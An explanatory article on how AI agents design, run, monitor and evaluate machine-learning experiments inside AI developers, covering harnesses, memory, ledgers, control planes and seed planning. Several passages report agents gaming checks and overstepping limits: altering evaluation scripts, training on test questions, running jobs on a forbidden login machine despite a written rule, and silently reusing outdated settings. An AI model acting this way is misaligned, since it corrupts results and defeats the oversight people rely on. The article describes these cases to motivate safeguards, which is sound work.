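# AI agents in AI development: designing experiments, monitoring training and diagnosing failures

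## How an AI model is developed and where agents take part

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out with software tools and reading the result. Companies that build language models now use agents for some of their own research and engineering. Agents write code for experiments, start and monitor training runs, look for the cause when a run fails, and analyse the results. A few years ago people did nearly all of this work, and they still make many of the decisions.

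### What training does

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and training means adjusting them. In pretraining, the first phase, a program feeds the model text and has it predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and it repeats this many thousands of times. One execution of the program is called a training run.

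A pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions badly, so developers go on to post-training, which includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The model is now training on its own output, and the result depends heavily on the scoring procedure. If the procedure rewards wrong answers, the run can appear normal and still produce a worse model.

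The scale of the work varies widely. In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, the company Pluralis describes how one researcher followed an open recipe and completed the main post-training stages on a single machine within weeks. Pretraining a competitive model, by contrast, takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic.

### One idea from question to decision

Suppose a team building a small model is deciding whether to add more scientific papers to the training text. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of building the three-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, warns that this can make a small model worse because papers, though full of knowledge, are written in a narrow and specialised style. The team can't determine the effect by reasoning alone, so it needs to run an experiment.

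Choosing the question takes human thought and almost no computing. But if the question is unimportant, even a flawless experiment wastes as much computing as a careless test of an important one.

The team then plans the experiment. It picks a baseline, the unchanged version to compare the new one with, and changes only the data mixture. If it also changed the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment), it could not tell which change had made the difference. It also chooses a scale. The standard small test at Hugging Face trains a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which takes about a day and a half on a machine with eight GPUs, or roughly 300 GPU-hours. The final SmolLM3 run used 11 trillion tokens. Results from small tests do not all carry over equally well to larger runs. In the company's experience, a change that hurts at small scale can safely be dropped, but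 one that helps needs a longer test before anyone relies on it. Because a run involves random choices, such as the order of the data, a careful plan also covers seeds, the numbers that fix those choices. Repeating a run with other seeds shows how much results vary by chance alone.

Somebody then has to write the code and prepare the data, which means collecting the papers, cleaning them and splitting them into tokens. This takes more working time than GPU time. Launching the run is quick. The team submits it to a cluster, a large group of connected machines that many people share, and scheduling software starts it when enough GPUs are free.

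Once a training run starts, it has to be monitored. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), in which the research organisation Epoch AI lists the tasks in AI research and development, describes this as watching runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge and correcting the run. In practice, someone checks the loss curve, the throughput (how many tokens the machines process per second) and the error logs, sometimes at night. This is light work for most of the run, but a problem that nobody notices can waste computing time on hundreds of GPUs.

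When a run goes wrong, the team restarts it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. The copy has to include the internal state of the optimizer, the part of the program that computes the adjustments to the model's weights; without it, the loss jumps after the restart. Finding the cause is harder than restarting and can take days. Hugging Face had to begin its main run again after a trillion tokens, and the restart and debugging together took seven days and 46,080 GPU-hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of how the developer of the Claude models uses them internally, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An agent traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag in about two hours; the company would have expected the work to take two to three days.

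After the run, the team evaluates the model. Loss is a poor guide for this idea. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because the next token is easier to predict, but it isn't necessarily more capable. So the team also tests both models on benchmark questions about science, common sense and mathematics. It sets aside some data for a final check and doesn't use it for training or for choosing between experiments. Evaluation takes far less computing than training, but teams still try to reduce it. Hugging Face used only 1,000 questions from most benchmarks and accepted some extra noise.

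The last step is to decide whether to drop the idea, test it at a larger scale or adopt it. An adopted change becomes part of the new baseline that the next idea has to beat.

Hugging Face ran more than 100 of these small experiments for SmolLM3, a project of roughly three months. Together with debugging, they took 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. At larger developers, final training runs take up a smaller share. Epoch AI estimates that they account for a minority of research computing at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest goes to experiments, basic research and the production of synthetic training data. Even so, Hugging Face thinks two or three people are probably enough to pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3, provided they have the machines.

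Time is the other constraint. Meta (2026) reports that one full manual cycle of work on the models that rank its advertisements takes days to weeks. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, 2026) note that even in MLE-bench, a collection of machine learning competitions used to test agents, a single run can last nine hours. An agent that writes code in minutes will still spend most of its time waiting for runs to finish, so faster coding alone can save only a limited amount of time.

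### Chatbots, fixed automation and agents

A chatbot can help at any of these stages, for example by drafting the plan or explaining an error message. But it stops after each answer, so the engineer has to decide what to do next, supply the context again and keep the work going when a training run outlasts the conversation. Meta built its Ranking Engineer Agent to address these limitations. The agent launches a training job, leaves a background system to wait for it to finish, and shuts down. When the job ends, the agent restarts with its records of earlier rounds and continues where it left off.

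Fixed automation, such as a hyperparameter search or an alert rule, is much older than agents and cannot deal with situations that its writer did not foresee. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that people choose before training. A person lists the settings and their permitted ranges, and the search program tries combinations, either at random or with a statistical rule that favours promising regions, and returns the best one. An alert rule is simpler and sends a message if the loss rises above a threshold. Both are inexpensive and predictable, but neither can deal with, for instance, a bug in the evaluation script that makes every score from the search meaningless.

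Zheng and colleagues write the agent's loop as a formula, which makes the contrast easy to see. With light changes of notation it reads

C(t+1) = Agent(I, C(t), R(t)), where R(t) = Execute(C(t), D).

Here I is the instruction, C(t) is the program at step t, D is the data, and R(t) is the program's output, including any error messages. A hyperparameter search changes only a few numbers in C, but an agent can rewrite the program itself, choosing each change after reading R.

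People still set the limits within which agents work. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026), the researcher sets the task, the metric, the baseline and the one block of code that the agents may change. One language model then reads the log of past experiments and writes a technical specification, a second turns it into code, and a third records the result. Within that block, the agents can introduce methods that no one listed in advance.

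Experiments can test whether this freedom is worthwhile, and random search is the obvious baseline. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system for aerospace control problems that includes such a comparison. Before each run, the agent must also commit to a hypothesis, an expected mechanism and a numerical prediction of failure, which serves as the criterion for abandoning the idea. Unlike a search program, an agent gives reasons for its choices, and it can produce them as easily after a run as before, which is a good argument for requiring them in advance.

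Working systems combine agents with ordinary scripts. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) presents an agent that covers the whole experimental cycle, but during training an ordinary script checks that the process is alive and reads the log file, without calling a language model. This helps keep the average language-model cost to eight cents a day. Agents also vary in how independently they work. Epoch AI rates independence from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works end to end with little or no human involvement. At 3, the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, and at 4 it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. On this scale, much of today's delegated work falls short of 5. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one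 human intervention.

### From automated tuning to daily use

In the 2010s, programs routinely searched over hyperparameters and, in some projects, over the layout of the network. Language-model agents for machine learning followed in 2023, and MLAgentBench, from that year, was an early test of whether they could carry out machine learning experiments. The AI Scientist, a system from 2024, goes from an idea through code and experiments to a written paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that one of the system's manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop, though the workshop accepts 70 percent of submissions. Agent Laboratory, another early system, split the work among agents with the roles of doctoral student, postdoc and professor. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it produced a paper for about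 $2.33.

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is the best early comparison of agents with people. It gave seven research engineering tasks to 61 human experts and to agents built on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but the experts made better use of extra time. They were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts. Those models are long out of date, so the result is now only of historical interest, as are the prices and success rates of other systems from that period.

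Agents moved into developers' daily work in 2025. Anthropic says its staff had until then copied short snippets out of a chatbot, but coding agents then began to edit whole files, and by 2026 agents were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents. At OpenAI, researchers used agents in January 2026 mainly for research and infrastructure code. By August they also relied on them heavily for technical help and for monitoring runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. In September the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation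 METR, finds that these capabilities are increasingly hard to measure.

### Who does what

In its account of the model M2.7, MiniMax describes how researchers and agents now divide the work. A researcher on the reinforcement learning team discusses an idea with an agent, which helps review the literature, keeps track of the experiment's specification, prepares the data and launches the run. During the run, the agent reads logs, analyses metrics, debugs, changes code and runs a quick test of the change. People step in for critical decisions and discussion. The company estimates that the model handles 30 to 50 percent of this workflow.

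People keep similar responsibilities across developers. At OpenAI, they choose the direction of research, decide which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system. Anthropic says people choose problems, judge which results to trust and recognise dead ends. Experiment design is no longer reliably a human task. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The table shows the usual division of work in late 2026, though some teams give agents more of the work and others less.

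| Stage | What an agent does | What people usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Reviews literature and past experiments, proposes hypotheses | Choice of problem and research priorities |
| Experiment plan | Drafts the specification, estimates the computing cost | Metric and baseline; approval of the plan and budget |
| Code and data | Writes and tests code, prepares datasets | Limits on what the agent may change; review of important changes |
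| Launch | Submits jobs, waits, resumes when they finish | Access rights and the ceiling on computing |
| Monitoring | Reads logs and metrics, flags or handles routine problems | Decision to pause or abandon a costly run |
| Repair | Traces the fault, changes code or settings, restarts the run | Failures outside the limits set in advance |
| Evaluation | Runs benchmarks, compares with the baseline, drafts an explanation | Judgement of which results to trust |
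| Decision | Recommends the next experiment, keeps or reverts small changes | Adoption into the main model, scaling up, deployment |

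## Equipping an agent to run experiments

A language model takes in text and produces text. It depends on surrounding software, called the harness, to edit a training script, start a job or recall last week's results. The harness gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions the model chooses, stores its notes and blocks actions that aren't allowed.

Changing the harness can change results considerably even when the model stays the same. In *RSI-Master*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, post-train a small language model for seven tests. Kimi K3 was the model making the decisions in both agents. When the researchers replaced open access to the machine with a fixed set of experiment tools, Claude Code's average score rose from 43.7 to 51.3. Codex's score barely changed, from 43.3 to 43.5, so better tools don't help every agent equally.

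The usual advice is to start simple. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 guide from Anthropic that recommends trying a single model call first, then adding fixed workflows and later autonomy only if the task requires them. Experiments often require autonomy because the result of one run determines what to try next.

### Tools for code, jobs and logs

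*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a small set of tools and the problems that came up in using them. A single agent worked on the design of an image-recognition network for about ten weeks and submitted roughly 150 training jobs, which used 2,400 GPU-hours.

The agent edited files from an ordinary command line. It used version control to save each successful change as a labelled snapshot and revert each unsuccessful one, so that leftovers from a failed idea could not affect the next test. Researchers must choose how much of the code an agent can edit. An agent that can edit only a configuration file can do little damage, but it can adjust only existing settings. In the first phase, 5 percent of the agent's ideas involved changes to the code. After the researchers authorised such changes and gave the agent access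 to published papers, 76 percent did. They made both changes at the same time and also gave the agent new instructions, so it is unclear which of the three caused the increase. The average gain from a successful idea was no larger than before.

The agent sometimes misread the job scheduler's free-text status messages, mistook waiting jobs for running ones and drew conclusions from meaningless results. The researchers fixed this with a small program that returned only "queued", "running" or "finished". They also allowed only one job at a time, which slows the work but means that each result follows from a single deliberate change.

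An experiment tracker stores metrics throughout a run. An agent that sees only the final score can miss a run that went wrong along the way. In this project, the agent rejected several runs because their training curves had diverged, even though their final scores looked acceptable.

An agent needs a tool for searching its logs because its model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. *Camyla* (2026), which describes an agent for medical imaging research, warns that debugging traces, compiler errors and training curves fill the context as trials accumulate. With a search tool, the agent fetches only the lines it needs.

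The harness should log the agent's own actions too. Ge and colleagues describe how users of Anthropic's research agent complained that it missed readily available information. The developers could not tell whether the cause was poor queries, badly chosen sources or failing tools until they recorded every step the agent took.

### Notes, ledgers and written procedures

The model loses its context when a session ends. If the context fills up during a long session, the harness has to replace older messages with a summary, which may omit the objective or the stopping rule. To preserve this information, the harness stores notes and records outside the model, called memory, for the agent to reread later.

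NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* has the agent record the current state of its work in a session diary, including its goal, subtasks, important files, decisions and progress. NVIDIA's *auto-research* (2026), the instruction file for the experiment loop, requires the agent to update this diary after forming a plan, before and after long jobs, and whenever the user changes direction. After an interruption, the agent reads the latest entry and restates the objective, the stopping rules, the current code branch and the last result before continuing. It also treats a user's remarks during a run as additions to the task unless the user explicitly changes the goal. This rule is sensible because NVIDIA found that follow-up questions sometimes derailed a session and ended it early.

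A ledger has one entry for every experiment, including the failures, mainly so that the agent doesn't repeat them. Safdar and Saadeldin used seven fields: a name, the motivation, the basis in the literature, the exact change, the expected cost, the result, and whether the agent kept the change. The agent filled in the motivation and expected cost before it submitted the job. The researchers briefly dropped the template to save tokens and report that the agent's decisions got worse.

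Written procedures, which NVIDIA calls skills, contain knowledge that applies to many projects. One of NVIDIA's explains how to use a particular machine, including where to store checkpoints and how to handle passwords. Without it, large files end up scattered across the disk. In NVIDIA's demonstration, an agent with these procedures trained a small model to count coloured stars in images. Accuracy on 64 held-out images rose from 25.0 to 96.9 percent in under an hour of a five-hour budget. The agent trained the model on example answers because reinforcement learning had not helped in an earlier session. Having a record of that failure saved work, but the task was easy because a script generated the images, so the agent could always produce more training data.

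### Evaluation scripts, budgets and permissions

The agent needs to run the evaluation script but should not be able to change it. Du and colleagues counted how many of the submitted experiments broke the rules, for example by altering the evaluation, training on test questions or substituting a different model. With open access to the machine, 8.2 percent of Claude Code's submissions and 32.9 percent of Codex's broke the rules. The fixed tools reduced these rates to 4.7 and 10.5 percent. Changes to the evaluation were the most common violation across the systems they examined. In the full RSI-Master system, which recorded no violations, the agents that run experiments receive overall scores but never see the test questions or answers.

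A budget can limit time, GPU-hours or the number of experiments. NVIDIA recommends setting one before a long session so that the agent concentrates on its best ideas instead of running broad sweeps. NVIDIA's agent also sometimes got stuck in a series of runs that were too short, or used too little data per step, to produce useful results. A budget does not prevent this, and NVIDIA relies on a researcher to notice it. A minimum run length would be easy to add.

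The main choice in setting permissions is between written rules and technical barriers. In its instruction file, NVIDIA forbids the agent to delete code history or launch heavy jobs without approval. It also suggests a mode that lets the agent run commands inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the machine, but requires review for anything outside it. Written rules alone are a weak safeguard. Safdar and Saadeldin had prohibited training on the login machine, the shared computer through which everyone reaches the cluster, but the agent tried it anyway. A script that rejected such commands solved the problem.

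### One cycle of Meta's Ranking Engineer Agent

Meta's agent for advertising models combines most of these parts in a working system. It has a planner and an executor, which share connections to the company's job scheduler, experiment tracker and code.

A cycle begins with ideas from two sources. The system looks for patterns among successes and failures in a database of past experiments, and a research agent studies the current model's configuration and proposes improvements. According to Meta, the most successful changes combined a new model design with a more efficient way of training, and neither source would likely have produced them alone.

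An engineer then works with the system on a detailed plan. The agent estimates the total GPU cost, and the engineer must confirm the approach before anything runs. A typical plan tests the ideas separately and in parallel, then combines the promising ones, and finally uses the rest of the budget on the best candidates.

The executor launches the jobs, shuts down while they train and resumes when they finish. If a job fails, the agent consults a runbook, a written list of common failures and responses. It drops jobs that ran out of memory or whose loss exploded, tries to debug infrastructure faults itself, and adjusts the plan within limits that engineers set in advance. When spending reaches a threshold, it pauses or stops the runs. The agent can work only on the code for ad-ranking models, and engineers grant its access rights after completing a checklist.

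At the end of the cycle, a logging component writes the configurations, metrics and outcomes into the database of past experiments. The executor returns the results to the planner, and the next round of ideas can draw on them.

Meta reports that in the first production use, the agent's work "doubled average model accuracy over baseline approaches" across six models. It also reports that early users proposed five improvements in the time they had previously taken to propose one, and that three engineers covered eight models, where it had previously needed two engineers per model.

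These figures are hard to interpret. Meta does not define accuracy or the baseline, and a literal doubling would be surprising because Meta says improvements to these mature models have become hard to find. The number may refer to the size of the improvements. The account also omits the computing cost, the number of failed experiments and how often engineers had to step in. The productivity figure counts proposals, and Meta does not report how many went into use. There is no comparison group, and early adopters may have been unusually keen or had unusually suitable projects. The account is therefore weak evidence of how much the system helps, though it is good evidence that such a system can run in production.

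### Taking the decision away from the agent

An agent that proposes a change, runs it and judges the result can go wrong unnoticed in many ways. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) divides the work among three components. A manager, usually a language model, proposes one limited change. A worker applies it and runs the training. The control plane, an ordinary program, reads the metric, decides whether to keep the change and writes the ledger. Neither the manager nor the worker can override the control plane.

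The control program opens each trial by creating a marker file. The manager then proposes a change, such as a lower learning rate, and gives a reason. The control program rejects the change before training if it touches a protected file, alters nothing or contains invalid values. Otherwise the worker runs the training, and the control program compares the resulting metric with the best so far. It keeps a better result and discards any other valid one. If the trial produced no usable result, it records the type of failure. It then adds exactly one entry to the ledger and deletes the marker. If the machine crashes during a trial, the marker remains, and no new trial can start until an operator has recorded the interrupted one as failed.

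Wong ran 1,445 trials on six tasks, from a simple statistical classifier to the pretraining of a small language model. They ended as follows.

| Outcome | Meaning | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Valid run, better than the best so far | 236 | 16.3% |
| Discarded | Valid run, no improvement | 662 | 45.8% |
| Runtime error | The training program crashed | 242 | 16.7% |
| Failed precondition | Impossible or malformed proposal, stopped before training | 220 | 15.2% |
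| Invalid configuration | Value outside the permitted range | 85 | 5.9% |

More than a third of the trials therefore produced no usable result. The rate ranged from 5 percent in classifying detector signals to 70 percent in language-model pretraining. None of these trials ended because an agent edited a protected file or submitted an empty change. Wong tested the safeguards against these two actions separately, with one forced case each, which is a weak test of the most important barrier.

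Wong also ran a loop that recorded only valid trials, to find out what a less careful log would miss. It omitted the 43 of 50 trials that failed. This rate of loss is not typical, because Wong had picked one task with a very high failure rate. All 30 trials on that task failed, so its log was empty and looked exactly like the log of a campaign that had never run.

A separate control program doesn't prevent a lucky result from looking like an improvement. In one campaign of 20 trials on the detector task, the best AUC, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen signal above a randomly chosen noise sample, rose from 0.775 to 0.783. But when Wong ran the baseline with five different seeds, it averaged 0.785, so the apparent improvement was within ordinary variation.

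Wong also tested the effect of memory. In 225 trials on the detector task, the manager saw either no history, a short summary of each past trial, or the summary plus the reasons behind each proposal. Every campaign started from the same program, with an AUC of about 0.89. After 15 trials, the average best score was 0.899 without memory, 0.939 with summaries and 0.941 with reasons added. Memory helped, and the reasons added almost nothing. However, only the prompts with memory included an explicit instruction not to repeat failed changes, so part of the gain may come from that instruction.

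The evidence on repeated mistakes is weaker. Summaries gave the lowest rate of repeated bad proposals in two of three smaller comparisons on the same task. In one of those two, the rate was 50 percent with summaries, and 80 percent both without memory and with reasons added. But many of the repeated proposals changed settings that had no effect in the mode Wong was using. On a synthetic task, summaries didn't change the rate, and adding reasons raised it slightly.

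In language-model pretraining, all 120 trials without memory failed, while three of the four campaigns with memory found improvements. Wong could not confirm that the campaigns had started from the same files, so does not count this result as evidence about memory. On the detector task, recorded digital fingerprints of the files showed that an earlier set of 15 campaigns had started from different versions of the program, and Wong reran them all. The rerun scripts also deleted the faulty ledgers, which shows that an append-only ledger is permanent only if no other program can change or delete its files.

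### Short summaries and full records

If memory helps, the next decision is how much of it to show the model. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *LabBook*, write this choice as a function:

c(t) = Γ(H(t−1), τ), and the agent then proposes x(t) from τ and c(t).

Here τ is the task, H(t−1) is the complete history of programs and results before round t, and c(t) is the part of that history the model receives. If the harness shows the model everything, c(t) equals H(t−1). A harness that selects from the history or summarises it uses a different Γ.

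LabBook combines a short document with a complete log. In each round the agent sees the latest program and its result, the best score so far, and its own notes on what it has tried and learned. It can make up to five requests to the log for a list of scores, an old program or a full result. It then writes the next program and a new version of the notes. On a set of 49 programming problems, the notes averaged 4.9 kilobytes after 50 rounds, and the log had grown to 543 kilobytes.

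Yuan and colleagues removed parts of this design in turn and ran each version for 30 rounds on nine optimisation tasks. The table gives each version's average score across the tasks. A score of 1 would mean that it had the best result of any version on every task.

| What the agent can use | Average score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and searchable log | 0.998 | $0.140 |
| Searchable log, notes erased each round | 0.979 | $0.143 |
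| Entire history in the context | 0.949 | $0.315 |
| Notes and the best past program, no search | 0.941 | $0.150 |
| Notes, no access to the log | 0.906 | $0.148 |
| No memory, independent attempts | 0.873 | $0.118 |

Removing the log worsened results far more than removing the notes. Showing the agent the entire history cost more than twice as much as the full design and gave worse results. In one run, after 43 attempts without improvement, the agent went back in round 77 to a program from round 33, added two new search steps and set a new best score. A summary could have recorded that the old approach worked, but not the details needed to reproduce the code. These tasks have precise scores, though, and Yuan and colleagues leave noisy experiments, which include most training runs, to future work.

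Other systems show the model less. In *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026), the harness stores the full history but gives the model only the best result, the last five experiments and a window of 20 messages. This keeps token use per step from growing, but in a 100-round loop like one MiniMax ran, the model would no longer see most earlier results. *Camyla* reduces each set of trials to a short lesson and passes on only the lessons. Both are reasonable ways to save tokens, but given the LabBook results, it makes sense to also let the agent look up the original records.

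### Wrong and outdated lessons

The lessons an agent stores in memory are inferences from past runs and can be wrong. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 cases in which an agent using memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model acting as judge traced 184 of these failures (52 percent) to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 70 cases. In 41 the agent applied a valid item where it did not hold, in 45 it misused one, and in 28 it overlooked a better one. In a simulated household, for example, one stored rule was that a task was complete once an object lay beside a lit lamp, although the record of the run that produced the rule contradicted it.

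Lee and colleagues therefore link each lesson to the record of the run it came from. The agent is supposed to check the record when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. Average success rose from 79.5 percent without memory to 87.0 percent with lessons alone and 90.2 percent with the links. Of the tasks that the agent normally solved without memory, it failed 6.5 percent with lessons alone and 4.5 percent with the links. It failed 9.7 percent when retested without memory, so a good part of the apparent harm from memory is chance.

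Deleting a bad lesson from an agent's memory may not be enough, because the agent can learn it again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent follows a wrong rule, its actions enter the record, and it later infers the same rule from that record. The paper's remedy is to store only what happened, write fresh advice for each task and discard the advice afterwards. Averaged over the nine combinations of three models and three sets of simulated tasks, the success rate was 60 percent with temporary advice, 54 with stored records alone, 49 with stored lessons alone and 49 with both records and lessons. Temporary advice did not do best in every combination, and the records can still carry an old error forward, but the case for storing records rather than lessons is fairly strong.

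Agents are also poor at noticing that a record is wrong. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports that altering values in memory raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points in tests on dialogues, and that 97 percent of the wrong answers cited the altered record. The model found no problem in two thirds of the cases when it was asked to find the fault without being told that the answer was wrong.

All three of these studies used games, simulated tasks or conversations, so their percentages may not carry over to machine learning experiments. Safdar and Saadeldin saw the problem in actual training runs. Their agent tuned its network on a dataset with 10 classes of images, then moved to one with 100 classes and a network nearly four times as large, and kept the old settings without saying so. Three of those settings were wrong for the new task. Switching off mixup, which blends pairs of training images,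 had raised accuracy by 0.68 points on the small task, but switching it back on raised accuracy by 0.77 points on the large one. The effects of label smoothing, which makes the training targets less absolute, and stochastic depth, which skips parts of the network at random during training, also reversed. Some of these differences are small, the smallest being 0.13 points, and the researchers did not repeat every run with other seeds. The agent began to recheck its settings only after a human told it to. The researchers suggest labelling each finding with the dataset, scale and training length at which it held, and retesting the most important ones when any of these changes.

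### One agent or several

When several agents work together, one can check another's conclusions before they enter the shared memory. In Du and colleagues' system, a main agent assigns research directions to workers, which run the experiments. Reviewers then compare the workers' claims with the original data, configurations and results, and the main agent uses their reports to decide what to do next. In one set of runs, the researchers found eleven cases where a review changed the next step.

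The complete system averaged 54.5 on the seven tests. It averaged 44.7 without reviewers, 44.9 when it ran one line of experiments at a time instead of using parallel workers, and 46.7 when it kept all the agents but lost the fixed tools. All three parts seem to matter, but the three lower scores are too close to show which part matters most. Some of the gain from parallel workers may come from using GPUs that a single agent would leave idle, but the researchers did not measure how much.

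Claude Code with the same fixed tools, but without this team of workers and reviewers, reached 51.3, only about three points below the full system. This result favours starting a new project with one agent, good tools and a complete ledger. A separate reviewer with access to the raw records is a sensible first addition. The reviewer needs to be explicitly responsible for checking, because agents in a team sometimes check less than an agent working alone.

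## Proposing and specifying an experiment

A reviewer can judge a result properly only if someone wrote down beforehand what the experiment was meant to test. People usually give an agent a vaguer goal, such as making the model better at science, and the agent has to turn it into a plan specific enough that another engineer could carry it out and tell whether it failed.

### From an aim to a plan

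The agent starts by turning the aim into a hypothesis, a claim that one change will cause one measurable effect. For example, it might replace "More scientific papers will help", which almost any outcome would fit, with "Raising the share of papers in the training text from 5 to 10 percent will raise accuracy on science questions by half a point", which can turn out to be false. The rest of the plan specifies the baseline, the metric, the number of seeds, the budget, when to stop, and which result would count against the hypothesis.

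Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had language models write 288 proposals for changes to small machine learning programs, and published the instructions they used. Each proposal had to describe a single change and name the exact models, features and settings, so that another engineer could carry it out from the text alone. The model that wrote a proposal then implemented it as a coding agent, with that text as its only instruction, and could not change anything else. Each run was limited to 15 minutes, and a separate evaluator, rather than the agent, computed and reported the score.

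Researchers asked GPT-6 Astra for a plausible idea that would worsen the score on a dog-breed recognition task. It proposed changing one setting of the classifier from 0.3 to 0.03, which makes the penalty on large parameter values ten times as strong. It named the function that should receive the new value and justified the change by noting that the classifier had 2,048 features to fit and few labelled pictures of each breed. The change made the score considerably better, but because the proposal was so exact, the run still showed clearly how that one setting affected the score.

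Vague proposals don't have this advantage. In a separate test, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5.1 both implemented the same 66 ideas. For 58 of them, the two versions scored nearly the same, within a quarter of the typical spread of outcomes. Some of the other eight ideas left a choice open, such as which extra data to use, so the two models effectively ran different experiments.

These instructions set no number of seeds and no threshold for success, and each idea got only one run. That is enough for a study of 288 ideas together, but a team deciding on a single idea needs more. The table shows a weak plan for the scientific-papers idea and a corrected version. The numbers are illustrative, except for the cost per run, which comes from Hugging Face's standard small test.

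| Part of the plan | Weak version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | More papers will help | Raising the share of papers from 5 to 10 percent raises accuracy on science questions by about 0.5 points |
| Single change | Add papers, adjust settings if necessary | Papers replace ordinary web pages; model size, total tokens, learning rate and code stay the same |
| Baseline | The previous model | Fresh runs of the current mixture with the same code |
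| Metric | See whether the model improves | Accuracy on a fixed set of science questions at the end of training, with common-sense accuracy as a check |
| Seeds | A few | 11 per mixture |
| Budget | None | 22 runs of about 300 GPU-hours, or 6,600 GPU-hours |
| Stopping rule | When the results look clear | One comparison, after the last run; a run that diverges counts as a failure of its mixture |
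| Result against the idea | None | A gain below 0.33 points, or a drop of more than 1 point in common-sense accuracy |

A coding agent could start on the weak plan at once, but the plan would also let it choose the benchmark after seeing the scores or stop after a lucky run. If it checked the results after every seed and stopped as soon as they looked good, its false positive rate would be far above the usual 5 percent. The rule about diverging runs is needed because the new mixture could make training less stable, and if the agent dropped the failed runs without reporting them, the mixture would look better than it is. The check on common sense is there because training on papers can make a small model worse overall even while its science scores rise.

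### How many seeds to run

Two training runs that differ only in their seed end with different scores. Suppose earlier baseline runs had a standard deviation s of 0.4 points between seeds, and the smallest gain worth finding, d, is 0.5 points. The team trains n models with each mixture, and each group of n models is called an arm. The difference between the two arms' average scores then has a standard error of s√(2/n), which is how far chance alone typically moves it.

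The team wants to limit two kinds of error. To mistake chance for an effect, in either direction, no more than 5 percent of the time, it accepts only a difference larger than 1.96 standard errors. It also wants to detect a true gain of d at least 80 percent of the time, a probability known as the power of the test. For that, d has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. With z_a = 1.96 and z_b = 0.84, this gives

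d = (z_a + z_b) · s√(2/n), and therefore n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d².

In the example, n = 2 × 2.80² × 0.4² / 0.5² ≈ 10.04, which rounds up to 11 seeds per arm. Rounding up also roughly covers the extra uncertainty of estimating s from the same runs. With 11 seeds, 1.96 standard errors is 0.33 points, the threshold in the repaired plan.

The number of seeds needed is inversely proportional to the square of d, so halving d quadruples it. To detect a gain of 0.25 points, the team would need 41 seeds per arm, or about 24,600 GPU-hours. With one seed per arm, it could reliably detect only gains of about 1.6 points or more. The 6,600 GPU-hours in the example already equal 4 percent of the compute Hugging Face used for all of its small experiments and debugging for SmolLM3. A team can't run a comparison of that size for each of a hundred ideas. It can screen ideas with single runs, which will miss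 most small gains, and save the full comparison for changes it is about to adopt.

Pairing can reduce the number of runs. The team gives both arms the same list of seeds and looks at the difference within each pair. A shared seed can give both runs the same starting parameters and the same order of data, so part of the luck cancels out. If ρ is the correlation between the paired scores, the team needs

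n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² (1 − ρ) / d² pairs.

With ρ = 0.5, the formula gives about 5.02, which rounds up to 6 pairs. A standard small-sample correction raises this to 7 or 8 pairs, or at most 16 runs instead of 22. If ρ is close to zero, pairing saves no runs. The scientific-papers experiment may not benefit much from pairing, because a different mixture changes which texts the model reads and in what order, and the shared seed may fix only the starting parameters. A test of a new learning rate suits pairing better. A few paired pilot runs give a rough estimate of ρ.

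All of this applies to one comparison that the team planned in advance, but an agent that picks the best of fifty trials has to meet a stricter standard.

### Predicting results before running them

An agent can write many such plans in the time it takes to run one, so it would help to know which are likely to succeed. Zheng and colleagues tested whether a language model can pick the better of two programs without running either. They formed 18,438 pairs from 895 programs that agents had written for 26 machine learning tasks. For each pair, they gave the model the task, both programs and a short written analysis of the data.

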